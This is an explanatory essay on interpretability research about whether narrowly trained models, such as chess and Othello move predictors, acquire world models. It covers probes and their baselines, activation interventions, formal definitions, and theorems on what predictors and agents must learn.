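# Do narrowly trained models acquire knowledge of the world beyond their task?

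## What the question means and how a model's knowledge is measured

A neural network trained for a single job, such as predicting the next move in written records of chess games, might also learn about the world that produced its training data. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, its weights, start out random. Training changes them little by little until the outputs come close to the right answers. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained such a network on 16 million games from the public Lichess database. The input was a string in standard chess notation, beginning for instance "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the only task was to predict the next character. The network received no board, no rules and no information about the players. But people produced those strings by moving pieces under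 fixed rules, and a good prediction depends on the pieces, the rules and the people, so training might leave information about all three in the network. Many people assume that such a network holds information only about its job. Some proposals for safe AI depend on this being mostly true, because they count on a system without knowledge of people or of its own training to have no means of deceiving anyone.

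Karvonen's network is a narrow model, meaning that it was trained from random weights on one kind of data. A system that learns from a single reward, such as the score in one video game, is also narrow. A specialised general model starts as a general model, typically a language model that has already processed much of the public internet, and its developers then train it further on something like chess games or X-ray reports. If a model specialised on X-ray reports has information about hospitals, it may have learned that information in its earlier training. Evidence about what models learn from narrow training therefore has to come from narrow models.

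Training can be more or less narrow, and training data in a single format can still cover many subjects. For example, a product review for a toaster can mention a house fire and the insurance claim that followed.

### What a model might know, and how firmly

Besides its literal input and output, a narrow model could hold information about four things:

- The hidden state of its task, meaning a fact about the environment that determines the data without appearing in the input. In chess this is the position on the board. The list of moves never spells it out, but it decides which moves are legal.
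- The source of the data, meaning the person, instrument, institution or organism that produced the input. For a chess record this is the two players, with their strengths and habits; for an X-ray it includes the scanner and the hospital.
- Its own situation. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge that it is a trained system, and of whether it is in training, under test or in use, together with the ability to act on that knowledge.
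- The wider world, which takes in everything else, from the existence of other games to the date of the French Revolution.

These kinds of knowledge differ in how much they help with the task and how easily a researcher can check them. Knowing the position helps a model predict the next chess move a great deal, knowing the players' strength helps somewhat, and knowing about the French Revolution has no obvious benefit. A short program can compute the true position from the moves, and Lichess publishes the players' ratings. For the wider world, nobody has a complete set of facts to check against, so a test covers only the facts that somebody thought to look for.

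A model can "know" something in three senses, each stronger than the last. In the weakest sense, the information is decodable, meaning that someone can work it out from the network's internal numbers. In a stronger sense, the model uses the information, so changing it inside the network changes the output to match. In the strongest sense, the model can reuse the information on a new task. Suppose a developer retrains the chess network to judge which side is winning. If the network already tracks the position, it should need fewer examples than an untrained network.

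A chess network may contain an estimate of the players' strength that can be decoded but that the network doesn't use. In that case, its predictions are the same as they would be without the estimate. If the network uses the estimate, it predicts more blunders in games between beginners. If the estimate is reusable, further training can apply it to a purpose that wasn't part of the original task.

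### Tokens, layers and activations

Language models, and many narrow models with the same design, process input that a program has split into units called tokens. A chatbot's tokens are usually words or parts of words, while Karvonen's network uses single characters from a vocabulary of 32. The network turns each token into a list of 512 numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, 8 in the smaller version and 16 in the larger.

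Karvonen's network is a transformer, the dominant design for language models. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second part, which transforms the list at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes a layer's output as its input plus the contributions of these two parts. Each layer thus adds to a shared running total.

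Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. They are computed anew for every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Any record the network contains of the game in progress must therefore be in the activations, so researchers look for it there.

### Probes and baselines

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a model's activations. The model itself stays frozen. The most common kind is linear:

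P = softmax(A·W)

Here A is the list of activations at one layer, and W is a table of weights that the researchers fit. In the chess study, A has 512 entries and W has 512 rows and 13 columns, one for each thing a square can contain: nothing, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Multiplying A by W gives 13 scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Karvonen fitted a separate table for each of the 64 squares at each layer, using 10,000 games from outside the network's training data, and tested the tables on 10,000 more.

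A probe's high accuracy means little by itself. At most 32 of a chessboard's 64 squares are occupied, so a probe that answered "empty" for every square would be right at least half the time. Running the same probe on an untrained or unrelated network gives a baseline, which shows how much of the accuracy is not due to training. Karvonen's best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, against 74.7% for a network with random weights, and only the difference is evidence of learning. Random networks do this well because their arithmetic scrambles the input without destroying it, and a probe can undo some of the scrambling.

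Probes sometimes predict a property almost as well from an untrained network as from a trained one. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, examined SynFlowNet, a narrow model that assembles molecules from purchasable chemicals. Its training reward was a computed score for drug-likeness. Linear probes predicted that score from the network's activations for 32,054 molecules with an R² of 0.586, where R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. An untrained network of the same design gave 0.581, and training added no more than 0.036 for any of the eleven properties tested. All of those properties are determined by a molecule's structure, which is in the input. Training did change the network, since only the trained version produces high-scoring molecules, but the probes could not detect what had changed, even when predicting the score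 used as the reward.

A different baseline tests whether the probe is memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) also trained probes on randomly assigned labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity. Probes with extra layers often have less, and part of their accuracy may come from memorisation. The SynFlowNet probes passed a random-label check but still failed the comparison with the untrained network. A careful study needs both baselines, because random labels detect memorisation by the probe and an untrained network detects information that was already in the input.

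*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan software found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper (2025) recommends comparison with many randomised networks instead of one, and a significance test:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

B is the number of randomised networks, and k is the number of them on which the probe does at least as well as on the trained one. With 100 randomised networks, the lowest possible p is about 0.01. In BERT, a general language model, probes for whether a film review was favourable beat guessing at every layer, but the test showed no significant difference between any layer and its randomised counterparts.

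The baseline also depends on which parts of the model the researchers randomise. In Pythia-160m, a small general language model, they kept the trained representations of single tokens and randomised only the layers above them. Before any layer had run, the token representations of place names predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45, so much of the apparent map was already in them. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end of the stack. This baseline measures only what the trained layers add, not the full effect of training, because training also produced the token representations.

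Even when a probe beats every baseline, it shows only that the information can be decoded from the model. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained language networks on data in which a property such as the tense of the sentence never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes recovered tense about as well from these networks as from networks whose task required it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this problem to the probe and the model learning separately, which means the probe's success does not show that the property is connected to the model's predictions.

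A failed probe is even weaker evidence, because the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot detect. Barez and colleagues say it is improper to conclude from low probe accuracy that information is "not encoded". This makes it hard to certify that a narrow model does not know something.

### Interventions

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a philosophical reason for going beyond probes. Any network that compresses its data well will contain numbers that correlate with the process behind the data. On the account they draw on, a correlate becomes a representation only when it plays a causal part in the model's behaviour and that part helps to explain the model's success. To test for this, researchers change the activations deliberately and observe the output. The simplest intervention adds a vector:

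x' = x + αp

Here x is the list of activations at some layer, p is a list of the same length that represents the fact in question, and α is a number that sets the strength and sign of the change. Researchers can use a column of a probe's weight table as p, since each column is a direction associated with one answer. They can also compute p by taking the average activations over one set of inputs, such as games between strong players, and subtracting the average over a contrasting set.

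In the chess study, Karvonen picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the vector for that piece on that square from the network's activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. If the network uses the decodable internal board to choose moves, its next moves should be legal on a board without the piece. Otherwise, it should keep outputting moves for the missing piece.

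The same formula can also remove a fact. For a yes-or-no property, setting α to −(x·p)/(p·p) cancels the part of x that lies along p, so the linear probe that supplied p can no longer read the property. If the model's performance then drops, the model probably relied on the information. If performance doesn't drop, the result is ambiguous, because a network may store a fact twice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two internal nodes each copy the input, and the output is on whenever either node is on. Switching off one node doesn't change the output, although both nodes belong to the mechanism.

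Positive results need controls as well. A large enough vector will disrupt any network, and Barez and colleagues warn that even a modest one can alter several features at once or produce the expected output by an unintended route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, set a stricter standard. They trained a small network, whose internal state consists of 192 numbers, to predict the motion of two colliding discs. They then edited that state once to represent a changed velocity and ran the network for twelve steps without further input. For an edit to pass, the predicted paths had to match a simulator's, unaffected quantities had to stay the same, and the edit's effects had to be distinguishable from those of random and wrongly aimed edits. Velocity edits passed, but edits to the discs' positions failed the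 controls for specificity, so testing velocity alone would have made the state seem more editable than it was.

A model can use information that is hard to decode from its activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes cases in language models where adding a vector steers the output as intended, although standard simple decoders cannot read the corresponding answer from the activations. The first two strengths of knowing are therefore only roughly ordered.

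To measure reuse, researchers have to change the task, retrain the network and compare it with one that lacks the earlier training. Probes and added vectors do not measure reuse.

### A definition of a world model

Researchers often call what these experiments look for a "world model", but they disagree about the term's meaning, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls "surprisingly ambiguous". In *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), Kori and Russo say a world model should capture the entities in an environment and the interactions that explain how the environment changes. Many systems of these kinds are explicitly built to model the world. But for information that a narrow model picks up incidentally, it is more useful to define a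 world model broadly, as an internal representation that mirrors the state or rules of whatever generates the data and that affects the model's output.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turned the part of this idea that concerns states into conditions that an experimenter can check. They start from a chain. A state of the world, s, gives rise to an input through some process of observation, o. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into activations, and the second part, f₂, turns the activations into an output. The activations contain a world model if a simple function g, such as a linear probe, can read from them a simplified description of the world, φ(s):

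g(f₁(o(s))) = φ(s)

For the chess network, s is the game as two people played it, o is the act of writing down the moves, and φ(s) is the current position. The description must also be simple, or at least intelligible to a person, because without limits on g and φ, one could find a "world model" in any activations.

Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. First, the world model must be learned, meaning that no equally simple function can compute the same description directly from the input. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens about systems with n changing quantities. Under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single number from such a system are enough to determine its full state. A network that receives those readings and seems to reconstruct the whole system may therefore only be passing on its input. The chess position meets the condition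 because it is not a linear function of the text.

Second, the world model must be emergent, meaning that no simple function can read it from the output. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative must represent sentiment, so finding that representation isn't evidence that the network has learned anything beyond its task.

A learned and emergent world model could still be idle, so Li and colleagues add two grades of causal involvement. Write z for the activations. A world model is causally complete if it alone determines everything the network outputs, so that for some function φ₂

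f₂(z) = φ₂(g(z))

It is merely causal if it determines one chosen aspect of the output, which a function q picks out and which varies from input to input:

q(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

Their example of the weaker grade is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its activations tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network produced favourable text when the researchers held this activation at one, and unfavourable text when they held it at zero. The activation controls the tone but does not determine the next character, so this world model is causal but incomplete. The network is also an early example of a narrow model with information about the source of its data, in this case the reviewer's mood. Other researchers later questioned how much the activation matters for prediction, but Li and colleagues consider those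 results unclear.

A complete world model may be attainable in synthetic tasks such as clock arithmetic, where the answer depends only on two numbers. In chess, a good predictor of human moves needs a world model that includes more than the position. Beginners and masters can reach the same position through different moves, and the best guess at the next move differs between the two games.

The definition concerns what is inside the network, not its performance. Li and colleagues would not credit a program with a world model if it predicted every position in noughts and crosses from a stored table of move sequences. They also leave actions and their results for later work, so a network that tracks the position in a chess game could have a world model without any general representation of how a knight moves. Beckmann and Queloz similarly distinguish understanding of the state of the world,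 which follows changing facts, from principled understanding, which captures the rule that connects those facts.

Real networks satisfy these equations only approximately, and the difference can matter. Li and colleagues point to a network trained on the board game Othello that represents the board internally but still relies partly on brittle rules of thumb. So a network can pass every test in the definition even when its world model accounts for only part of what it does.

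## What theory says a model must learn, and what it can ignore

Suppose a coin is equally likely to come from either of two factories. Coins from factory A land heads 80% of the time, and coins from factory B 20%. A program sees the result of each toss and must then state the probability that the next toss lands heads. Nobody tells it about the factories.

Before the first toss, the best forecast is 0.5. If the coin then lands heads, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from A:

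P(A) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

The best forecast for the next toss is therefore 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.68. A second head raises P(A) to about 0.94 and the forecast to about 0.76.

A program that ignores the coin's origin predicts worse. Developers usually train predictors with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the actual outcome. A program that always answers 0.5 gets a penalty of 1 bit per toss. The best forecaster's penalty averages 0.90 bits on the second toss and approaches 0.72 bits as evidence about the factory builds up. Training that lowers the penalty therefore pushes a network towards outputs that depend on the factory, although the factory never appears in the data.

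### What a forecaster can ignore

The program doesn't have to calculate P(A) as such. Each head multiplies the odds of factory A by four and each tail divides them by four, so the only thing that matters is d, the number of heads minus the number of tails:

P(A) = 4^d / (1 + 4^d), and the forecast is 0.2 + 0.6 × P(A)

A program that keeps d can discard the order of the tosses and how many there were. It can also ignore any fact about the factories that doesn't affect the forecast, such as where they are or what metal they use. If "factory A" were two factories that both made 80% coins, it would be impossible to tell them apart from any number of tosses, and a perfect forecaster could treat them as one.

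Statisticians have a name for what remains. A summary T of the past x is a sufficient statistic if it predicts the future as well as the whole past does:

P(future | x) = P(future | T(x))

A sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be computed from any other sufficient statistic. It then has the same value for all pasts that give the same probabilities for the future. The full list of tosses is sufficient but not minimal, while d is both. P(A) is also both, since it and d can be computed from each other. The theory determines what information an ideal predictor needs, but not how the predictor represents it. A network could store a count or a probability, and it wouldn't need a concept of a factory in either case.

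The word "future" in the definition covers more than the next observation. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that repeats a cycle of three symbols: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" can be sure that the random bit comes next, so the chance of a 1 is 50%. After "10" the observer could be at either of two points in the cycle, and the chance of a 1 is also 50%. But the symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and may be 1 in the second. A predictor that treated the two pasts as the same would predict the next symbol equally well but make avoidable errors on the one after it. A board-game network that treated all positions with the same legal next moves as the same would have this problem too.

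A recurrent network carries a fixed-size set of numbers from one token to the next. To make the best possible next-token predictions, it must provably keep in those numbers all the information that matters for the whole future. A transformer can consult the earlier tokens again at every step, so it could in principle recompute some of that information when needed. Shai and colleagues therefore treat the same claim about transformers as a hypothesis to test.

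### Belief states inside transformers

Their test data came from hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token with each move. The ideal observer's belief state is a list η of the probabilities of the hidden states, and each new token changes it by the rule

η′ = ηT / (ηT·1)

T is a table for the token just seen, and each entry is the probability of moving from state i to state j while emitting that token. Dividing by ηT·1, the sum of the entries of ηT, makes the new probabilities add up to one. For the coin, the table for heads has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the rule gives the same result as the calculation above.

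One of the models, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the points an observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences and fitted a linear map from the 64 activations of its last layer to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations formed the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it held up when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the mapped activations collapsed to a point.

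The picture is weaker evidence than it looks. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that in Mess3, as with the coin, the beliefs and the next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other. Anyone can therefore recover the fractal from the network's output, so it doesn't meet Li and colleagues' requirement that a world model be emergent.

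A different process, Random-Random-XOR, avoids this problem. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same forecast for the next token. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between belief states in the transformer's activations and compared them with the true distances, finding an R² of 0.95. When they compared the activation distances with distances between next-token forecasts instead, the R² was only 0.31. The trained network had kept distinctions it didn't need to predict the next token. The whole geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

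Optimal prediction doesn't require this linear layout. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without it. The layout does appear regularly in trained networks, and *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that it also occurs in recurrent ones.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers use their beliefs, which Shai and colleagues had not done. Their data came from two simple automata that respond to each other's outputs. The transformers held a separate belief about each automaton, and linear probes recovered both with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the belief about one automaton with a belief from a different history. This closed about 98% of the gap between the original forecast and the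 correct forecast for the edited beliefs, although such steering worked less well for some other processes.

Separate beliefs also take less space. If each automaton has ten possible states, a joint belief takes 99 numbers, because it assigns a probability to every pair of states, while two separate beliefs take 18 in total. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) similarly predicts that hidden factors that don't interact should occupy directions at right angles to each other. A chess record also comes from two interacting agents, so a network trained on chess records might represent each player separately.

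The effect persists in more realistic data but is harder to isolate. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used a steered language model to write text that depended on a hidden variable with eight states. A student model's activations contained a noisy version of the ideal observer's belief, but a control model that had seen the eight states just as often came within about 0.08 R² of the student. The paper attributes that small difference to the student's knowledge of how one state constrains the next. Balcells and colleagues found belief states in six general language models reading long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. Belief tracking therefore isn't confined to tiny networks, though none of the six is a narrow model.

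The processes that Shai and colleagues studied had three to five hidden states and at most three tokens. For chess or ordinary language, a complete belief state would have more dimensions than the network has activations, so any real model must compress it. The theory of optimal prediction does not determine which distinctions a limited network will drop.

### The good regulator theorem

A model can forecast passive data well without capturing what would happen if someone intervened. For example, a program can forecast rain from a barometer without any information about whether turning the needle by hand would bring rain. Kim (2026) states this as a general proposition in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, and adds that a state sufficient for prediction may lack distinctions that matter for choosing actions. Separate theorems are therefore needed to establish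 what systems that act must learn.

The best-known result dates from 1970, when Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their regulator responds to the state of a system, and a good one makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Varying the response to the same state either has no effect or makes the outcome less predictable. So at least one best regulator gives a single fixed response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model.

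Such a mapping doesn't have to contain any information about the system. If shutting a valve always produces the desired outcome, for example, a regulator that keeps the valve shut whatever happens is optimal and satisfies the theorem. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the proof covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex".

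As a replacement, they prove that whenever an agent keeps itself and its environment within some set of acceptable conditions, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently with its inputs. This applies very widely because the beliefs can be very simple. If a heater that is always on keeps a room warm, an observer can interpret its state as an unchanging belief that the room is in some acceptable condition. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, shows probabilistically that the more a regulator shortens the shortest possible description of a system's output, the more this favours pairs of world and regulator that share information. None of these results shows that a particular successful controller has learned how its environment works.

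### Agents that adapt to many changes

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) reaches a stronger conclusion, but assumes much more about what the agent can do. The agent makes one decision, and a known utility function scores it. The environment consists of variables that cause one another, such as a treatment, a disease and its symptoms. Someone changes the environment by fixing a variable or transforming its values, and tells the agent what changed. The agent must decide well after every such change to any of the variables, including those it can't observe, and after every random mixture of changes. The result also requires that the decision not affect the variables that determine the score, and that the best policy depend on the environment's probabilities.

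For almost all tasks of this kind, the agent's optimal policies are enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how widely the utility varies but not its average. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, its policies give an approximate causal model, whose error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after any of these changes.

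The proof turns the agent's decisions into measurements. Suppose that a doctor works in a ward where everyone has taken a certain drug, and that 20% of these patients have a disease. Treating a patient scores +1 if the disease is present and −1 if it isn't, and not treating scores 0. The average score for treating is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so an optimal doctor doesn't treat. In a second ward everyone has the disease, and treating scores +1. Now let the patient come from the first ward with probability q and from the second with probability 1 − q. The average score for treating is

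−0.6q + (1 − q)

which is zero at q = 0.625. An outsider who doesn't know how common the disease is can raise q until the doctor stops treating, and then work backwards: 1 − 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.2. Repeating this for patients who haven't taken the drug shows whether the drug affects the disease, and further mixtures fill in the rest of the graph.

The graph includes only causes of the utility, so the agent can ignore any variable that doesn't affect the utility, just as the forecaster can ignore the metal in the coin. Richens and Everitt also note that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't ensure that training produces one, because the training data may not contain enough information to identify it.

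### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the agent always sees the current one. An action a taken in state s leads to state s′ with a probability P that doesn't change over time. A goal can be a sequence, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences, and its depth n is the number of steps in the longest one. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

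|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a transition has a probability of 0.3, the depth is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it meets this standard at a great enough depth. Rare transitions are an exception, because the error can be large compared with their probability.

An example shows how the proof works. A robot has a button that opens a door 30% of the time. The experimenter lets it either pull a red lever and then aim for at most k openings in ten presses, or pull a blue lever and aim for more than k. When k = 2, the red lever's goal has a 38% chance of success, so a perfect agent pulls the blue lever. When k = 3, that chance is 65%, so the agent pulls the red one. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the median number of openings is three, so the probability that a press opens the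 door is near 0.3.

These goals are close to being questions about probabilities, so it isn't surprising that an agent that handles all of them well must have the answers. The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the agent is competent at such goals, though the proof needs only a small subset of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) reduces the requirement further, to choices between two sequences, and extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent sees incompletely. But in that extension the goals still refer to the hidden states. If they refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying world.

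Richens and colleagues tested the extraction on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the agents' experience grew from 500 to 10,000 steps. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals. However, these agents were built to learn a model from experience and plan with it. The experiment confirms that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's choices alone, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would develop one.

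"Contain" also has a limited meaning here. The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour, described by its whole policy, determines the transition probabilities. It doesn't show that the agent uses them when it plans. Other researchers recover an environment's dynamics from an agent's value estimates, which are closer to its internal workings.

### Agents that look one step ahead

In the same paper, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at a large class of goals without any of this. They call an agent myopic if it pursues only goals that it must achieve with its first action. They show that even if such an agent is optimal for every starting state and every set of target states, its policy places no limit on any transition probability, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

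In the proof, an optimal myopic agent needs only to identify which action is most likely to reach each target from each state. If all actions in an environment have identical effects, they are equally good for every target, so every policy is optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. An observer who sees only the policy can't rule out such an environment, and therefore can't bound any of the transition probabilities.

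If a red button opens a door 30% of the time and a blue one 20%, the optimal agent presses red. It would also press red if the figures were 90% and 80%. Its choice therefore shows which button is better but not how often either one works, which we would need to know to simulate a series of presses. The sizes of the probabilities start to matter when a goal takes several steps, because the agent may then have to compare a route that needs three successes in a row with one that needs a single, less likely success.

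A next-token predictor has to track hidden causes, while a myopic agent needs to learn much less, even though both are scored one step at a time. The predictor must give probabilities, and it has to infer the hidden state from a series of observations. The myopic agent only has to choose an action, and it sees the state directly. In the coin example, someone who only has to call heads or tails can go by whichever side has come up more often. The caller still needs d but not the figures 80% and 20%, because the same calls would be best if the factories' coins landed heads 60% and 40% of the time.

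The theorem shows that a myopic agent can perform perfectly without knowing the transition probabilities. A trained agent may still learn them for other reasons, for instance because they help it generalise from limited data.

### What the theorems imply for a narrow model

A fact is relevant to a narrow predictor if it changes the forecast, and the model can ignore all others. The relevant facts may differ from those suggested by the developer's description of the task. For example, the strength of the players in Karvonen's chess records is relevant because it affects which moves come next.

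The theorems about agents apply to agents that can handle many goals or many changes to their environment, and many narrow systems can't. An agent trained to win one game in one setting may need long plans, but it can win without succeeding at every artificial goal in the proof or coping with every change to the game's causes. The theorems therefore don't show that it has a model of the game's dynamics. If its developers train it on many goals or many altered environments, the guarantee covers only the states of the game environment or the causes of the agent's score. A warehouse robot could meet all the conditions and still have no information about things outside the warehouse that don't affect its work.

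These results all concern ideal or nearly ideal performance, which real training doesn't reach. A model may never learn to track a hidden cause that would improve its average forecast by only a thousandth of a bit, because the capacity needed could improve its forecasts more elsewhere. Real networks can also retain information that no theorem requires, as Ravichander and colleagues found when they probed for tense.

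## What models trained only on game moves learn about boards and players

Board games let researchers compare real networks with the theory, because a short program can compute the hidden state after any list of moves. The first detailed studies used Othello, which has simpler rules than chess. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A written record lists only the squares where the players put their discs. Because a disc can change colour several times, working out which moves are legal means tracking the flips through the whole game.

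### Othello-GPT and its internal board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in such records. It has 8 layers, each with 512 activations per move. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty, and nothing in the tokens indicates which squares are neighbours. An earlier study by Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues found that a transformer can learn to predict legal chess moves from records alone, but it did not examine the network's activations.

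One version of Othello-GPT learned from about 140,000 championship games between people, and the other from 20 million games of random legal moves. The random games contain no strategy, so the main thing to learn from them is which moves are legal. On new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

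Othello has far too many possible games for a network to memorise them all, but Li and colleagues still tested for memorisation. They removed every random training game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games from training. A network trained on the rest still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, getting 20.4% of squares wrong at the best layer, compared with 26.7% for an untrained network. Adding one layer to the probes cut the error to 1.7% for the model trained on random games and 9.4% for the one trained on championship games. The extra layer barely helped on the untrained network, where the error stayed above 25%, so the probe's greater power does not explain the improvement.

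To test whether the network uses this internal board, Li and colleagues edited it. They picked a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black:

x' = x − α · ∂L/∂x

L is the probe's error measured against the altered board, and α is the step size. Editing a single layer is unlikely to work, because later layers bring in information about the original board from earlier moves. The most successful edits changed every layer from the fourth to the last.

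If N moves are legal on the altered board, the network's N most probable moves should be exactly those. Li and colleagues counted the legal moves that were missing and the illegal ones that had taken their place. Against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The method also worked on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorised sequences can't explain this result, because none would lead to those boards.

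Li and colleagues also edited each version's internal board one square at a time and measured how much the probability of a given move changed. In the version trained on random games, the probability depended almost entirely on the squares that made the move legal. It also depended on many other squares in the version trained on championship games, as one would expect if that version had learned some strategy.

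### A board of "mine", "yours" and "empty"

The linear probes had failed because of their labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move. In the same network, linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% for linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty". Guessing the most common content of each square at each point in the game gave 61.8%.

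For either player, a move is legal only if a row of the opponent's discs ends in one of the mover's own. With the relative labels "mine" and "yours", the network can apply this one rule on every turn, whereas with black and white it would need two versions. But a direction that stands for "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe for black can't use it. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from a failed probe that the information is absent, and this case shows why.

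With the right labels, editing the model's internal board takes a single addition, x' = x + αp. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the earlier method. Erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs that had just changed colour, although the board probes are not trained to detect flips.

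However, the board doesn't explain everything the network does. If the network always worked out the board and then derived the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end. By then few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. The network still uses the board late in the game, since editing the board representation at that stage cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of reaching the same answer, and other researchers have since described Othello-GPT as a collection of heuristics.

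### One network, several sets of rules

Othello-GPT's training games all followed the same rules. In most real data, several processes produce sequences that look alike, and a good predictor has to infer which process produced the sequence. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (*MetaOthello*, 2026) created this situation by training transformers on mixtures of two games that use the same notation. In one mixture, half the games followed the standard rules and half followed a variant called NoMidFlip, in which a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped row. The same list of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards.

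For a list of moves s that is legal in both games, the ideal forecast for the next move x is

P(x | s) = P(A | s) · a(x) + P(B | s) · b(x)

A and B are the two games. The term a(x) is one divided by the number of legal moves in game A if x is legal there, and zero if it is not. The term b(x) is defined the same way for game B. This is the coin example with two sets of rules instead of two factories. The ideal predictor needs both boards and the probability of each game.

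The trained network came close to this ideal while representing both boards in much the same way. Probes trained on one game could edit the network's representation of the other game's board almost as well as that game's own probes. The two representations differed most on the squares whose contents were most likely to differ between the games. From the fifth layer on, a linear probe could also read the probability of each game with about 90% accuracy.

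Chawla and colleagues traced this estimate to three components in the fourth and fifth layers and steered them before any move had revealed which game was being played. Without steering, 48% of the probability on moves legal in only one of the two games went to moves from the standard game. Steering in one direction raised this share to 68%, and steering in the other lowered it to 1%. Steering a comparable component elsewhere in the fifth layer had no effect.

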